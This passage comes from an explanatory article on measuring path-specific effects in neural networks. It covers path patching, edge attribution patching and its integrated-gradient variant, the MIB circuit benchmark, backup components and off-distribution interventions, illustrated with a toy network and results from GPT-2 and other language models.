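| $x \to b \to y$ | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $x \to y$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 6 | 14 | 14 |

The differences come from the product $ab$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $a$ rises by 4 and $b$ by 2, so $4 \times 2 = 8$ of the output appears only if both change. Removing either path loses these 8, so the removal effects count them twice. Adding either path alone doesn't produce them, so the addition effects leave them out. If the paths are added one at a time, the later one gets all 8. Each path comes later in half of the orders, so each gets 4 on average.

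### Path-specific effects

The idea of an effect along chosen paths comes from causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines the path-specific effect as the change in the outcome when edges on the chosen paths transmit the new values and all other edges transmit the values from the reference situation.

In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The manufacturer wants to know how well the drug would work without this side effect. To find out, we have to deactivate the path from the drug to the headache. Setting everyone's headaches to zero would not answer the question, because it would also remove headaches that have other causes.

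Such effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the drug's direct effect and its effect through aspirin are both zero, yet the drug cures the patient.

Pearl proves a different relation, in which the total effect equals the effect of adding one group of paths plus the decrease from removing all the others. In the running example, adding the path through $a$ raises the output by 4, and removing the other two paths together lowers it by 10, so the total effect is 14. In a linear model, removing a path undoes exactly what adding it does, so the paths' separate effects also add up to the total.

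### Path patching

We can measure path-specific effects in a neural network by rerunning the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied the repeated-names circuit in GPT-2 small, did this for connections between attention heads. To measure how one head affects a later one, the researchers ran the original prompt with the first head's output taken from another prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values. They recorded what the later head would have computed, then ran the original prompt again with only that value changed. Freezing the heads blocks every route through a third head but not routes through MLPs, so one measured connection can still contain many paths.

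Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Whenever several nodes use the same value, they give each of them its own copy, and they repeat this all the way back to the input. Every path then starts from its own copy of the input. For the running example, this gives

$$G(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 2x_1(x_2 + 1) + x_3.$$

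If all three copies equal $x$, the result is the original output. To remove a path, we set its copy to the baseline.

The gap between the effect of removing a path and the effect of adding it grows quickly with depth. In the longer example network, the output rises by 434. Removing the path $x \to a \to y \to c \to z$ lowers the output by 360, and adding that path alone raises it by 8, while its path contribution is 125⅓. Over all nine paths, the removal effects add up to 1,298 and the addition effects to 18.

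Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test an explanation of induction heads, which continue repeated text. If a text contains "Newport Folk", such a head predicts "Folk" the next time "Newport" appears. In a two-layer model, they kept the paths included in the standard explanation and fed a different, randomly chosen text into the other paths through two induction heads. They measured the change in the model's loss at each word. On a scale where 0% means no better than disconnecting both heads and 100% means no change on any example, the standard explanation scored 28.2%. Adding paths from a few more preceding words, and paths for one head's separate tendency to repeat words it has seen, raised the score to 73.5%.

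### When path effects add up

The separate copies of the input connect interventions to derivatives. Only one path leads from each copy to the output, so the derivative of $G$ with respect to a copy is that path's influence. The path contributions are therefore the Integrated Gradients scores of the copies.

If we change copy $p$ by $\delta_p$, the output changes by

$$\Delta G = \sum_p \frac{\partial G}{\partial x_p}\,\delta_p + \frac12\sum_{p,q}\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial x_p\,\partial x_q}\,\delta_p\,\delta_q + \cdots$$

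For very small changes, the first sum dominates and the effects of the paths add up. If $x$ rises from 2 to 2.01, the three paths separately raise the output by 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01, and together by 0.1102. The extra 0.0002 comes from the interaction between $a$ and $b$. For larger changes, the effects still add up if no two paths interact, even when individual paths are nonlinear. In $y = x^2 + \text{ReLU}(x)$, removing a path, adding it and computing its contribution all give the same number.

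If paths interact, the measured effect of one path can depend on the conditions of the measurement, so 12 and 4 are both correct for the path through $a$. The causal effects of individual paths therefore need not sum to the total, and a path's conserved score need not match the result of any single intervention.

Averaging a path's effect over all orders gives its Shapley value, with the paths as players, and these values do add up to the total change. The Shapley value equals the path contribution in any network built only from sums, products and multiplication by constants, because every product in $G$ then contains each copy at most once. Both methods divide such a product's change equally among the copies that have to change together, so they agree in the running example and in the longer network.

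A nonlinear operation on a single path can break the agreement between path contributions and the average over intervention orders. Suppose we replace $a = 2x$ with $a = x^2$, computed in one step. The average over orders is still 8, 4 and 2, because the interventions only switch between the values at $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, which haven't changed. But the path contributions are now 9⅓, 2⅔ and 2. Halfway along the integration line, $b$ has made half of its total increase but $a$ only a quarter, so the increase in $b$ is multiplied by smaller values of $a$ than before.

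Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much interactions matter in real language models. They define a single component's interaction as the effect of removing it from the clean run minus the effect of restoring it in the corrupt run, which for $a$ in the running example is $12 - 4 = 8$. They prove that the interaction's size is at most the product of three quantities: how far the component's output moves, how far everything that bypasses the component moves, and the largest curvature of the rest of the network in between.

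The interaction is therefore small when the two prompts are similar. In GPT-2 small, the rankings of attention heads by removal and by restoration had a correlation of 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For the repeated-names task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupt prompt swapped the two names but 0.509 when it used different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with different names fell to 0.15. Whether a head appears important on this task thus depends heavily on whether it is removed or restored.

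### Predicting the effect of patching an edge

Exact patching requires a new run of the model for every edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLPs, input and output. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives the edge from $u$ to $v$ the score

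$$(u_{\text{corrupt}} - u_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{\text{in}}},$$

where $L$ is the quantity of interest and $v_{\text{in}}$ is the input to $v$. Like any edge score, this covers all the paths through the edge, so the success or failure of EAP is only indirect evidence about single paths.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects, and the true effects were typically about half as large as the estimates. As they moved the value of the edge with the largest error towards its corrupt value, the output changed quickly at first, then levelled off, so the derivative at the start exaggerated the effect. EAP still recovered known circuits better than an established patching-based search on two of three tasks.

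Saturation causes the opposite error. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addresses this with EAP-IG, which averages the derivative over several steps between the corrupt input and the clean one. Five steps were enough in the paper's tests.

EAP sometimes predicts removal effects better than EAP-IG. For the edges into $y$ in the running example, EAP gives the exact removal effects, 12, 8 and 2, because the output is linear in each edge when the others stay fixed. With many steps, EAP-IG gives 8, 4 and 2, which add up to the change in the output but underestimate two of the three effects. EAP-IG does better with a saturated ReLU, because EAP gives zero there.

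Hanna and colleagues found similarly mixed results on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG scores correlated with exact patching at above 0.8 on every task, and EAP scores always correlated less strongly. But EAP-IG's total error was not consistently smaller than EAP's.

They also tested whole circuits by setting all the edges outside the circuit to their corrupt values and measuring faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the essential edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP, which EAP-IG included. On the repeated-names task, circuits from exact patching soon exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, whereas those from both approximations levelled off at about 0.6.

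Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the errors to the curvature of the network after the patched component. If patching changes a component by $\delta$, the leading error is $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that component. They compute this term with one additional backward pass, or split the change into several steps and correct each step. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

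| Model and task | Derivative only | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, repeated names | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, repeated names | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later year | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 48.7% |

Large errors can make important components rank too low. One head in the repeated-names circuit ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the derivative, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The remaining errors on factual questions are harder to explain. Integrated gradients along the patch, which should also approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, left an error of 40.6% in Gemma-2-2B. Since two different corrections leave nearly the same error, too few steps are probably not the main cause.

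Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two types of failure that make derivative-based scores miss important components, and proposed a fix for each. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead measures a few effects exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the other estimates. But even perfect estimates of this kind describe one component at a time.

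### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on several models and tasks. Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark uses the ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It patches everything outside each circuit with values from a corrupt prompt and measures faithfulness $f$, which is 0 if the circuit does no better than the fully patched model and 1 if it matches the intact one. The main score is the area between the curve of $f$ and the line $f = 1$, so lower is better, and values of $f$ above 1 also count as error.

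| Ranking method | Repeated names, GPT-2 | Repeated names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .75 | .72 | .73 | .74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | .02 | .49 | .36 | – |
| EAP | .03 | .15 | .07 | .18 |
| EAP-IG | .03 | .02 | .08 | .22 |

EAP-IG did best on average, though not in every case. Surprisingly, exact patching, which EAP is meant to approximate, did much worse than both approximations on Qwen-2.5, though it had the best score on GPT-2. In a model trained to implement a known circuit, it separated the circuit's edges from the others less well than a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may partly explain these poor results. They also point out that the effect of patching one edge may not predict the effect of patching many together. Because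 the benchmark tests sets of edges, interactions between edges can make even exact individual effects a poor guide to the best set.

Later work supports this distinction, since a method designed to find faithful circuits did poorly at predicting the effects of patching single components. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) changes the backward pass to account for interactions. Zhang and Wang found that its scores predicted patching effects less accurately than plain derivatives did on 12 of 13 tasks.

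The latest methods learn to score sets directly. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (*Slaying the Hydra*, 2026) repeatedly patch whole sets of attention heads, moving from large sets to smaller ones, and train a ranking to favour heads in sets with large effects. On MIB's public test data, their circuits were closer to the intact model than those from *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), another learned method. Removing their circuits also did more damage to the target task, even after subtracting the damage to other tasks.

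### Backup components

An experimenter who ablates a component measures how the network behaves without it, including any compensation by other parts. Take a network with a main component and a backup:

$$m = x, \qquad r = \text{ReLU}(1 - m), \qquad y = m + r.$$

At $x = 1$, the main component supplies the whole output of 1 and the backup is off. If we set $m$ to zero, the backup switches on and the output is still 1. The ablation suggests that $m$ does nothing, although $m$ produced the output in the intact network.

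Path scores separate the two effects. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the direct path from $m$ to $y$ contributes 1, and the path through the backup contributes −1. An intervention can also separate them. If we reset only the value $y$ receives directly from $m$ and let the backup receive the original $m$, the output falls to 0. The ablation was misleading because it changed both paths at once.

Real models behave similarly. GPT-2's repeated-names circuit contains backup name movers, which take over when an experimenter disables the main ones. *Slaying the Hydra* reports that removing the backups lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.74, while removing the main name movers lowered it by 0.14. When the researchers held varying sets of later components at their original values so that they could not compensate, removing the main name movers lowered the preference by 1.16 and removing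 the backups lowered it by 0.60.

Group effects can also be misleading for reasons other than compensation. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small damaged performance on this task less than patching only the circuit's 26 heads. Redundancy also weakens tests that keep a circuit and patch the rest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components that decide by majority vote, where any majority of them reproduces the output perfectly.

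A large contribution is therefore not necessarily wrong when the ablation effect is small. But compensation is not the only possible explanation for the difference. For example, Chen and colleagues found first-layer components that receive high credit on every prompt.

### States the model never reaches

Interventions can also disturb a network in ways unrelated to the question being studied. Setting values to zero, as in the ablation test on BERT, carries this risk.

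Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem with random noise. They gave GPT-2 short texts such as "The organization estimates that 40-" and asked which heads use the number to choose the next one. The model continued with a number 88.1% of the time. When they added noise to the number in one head's input, this rate fell to 82.5%, but when they replaced the number with a different one, the rate was 88.0%. When they changed the input to all heads, the rate was 26.9% with noise and 88.1% with a different number. The noise made the input stop looking like a number, so it also picked out heads that may only detect that a number is present.

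Patching with values from a real input ensures that each patched value is possible, but it can still create combinations that no input produces. In the running example, every input gives $b = a/2 + 1$. Removing the path through $a$ creates the state $a = 0$, $b = 3$, and adding it alone creates $a = 4$, $b = 1$, neither of which any input produces. The path contribution of 8 uses only states that occur for some $x$ between 0 and 2. In a language model, though, the points on the integration line are blends of word embeddings that correspond to no text, so the averaged derivatives also depend on states that text doesn't produce.
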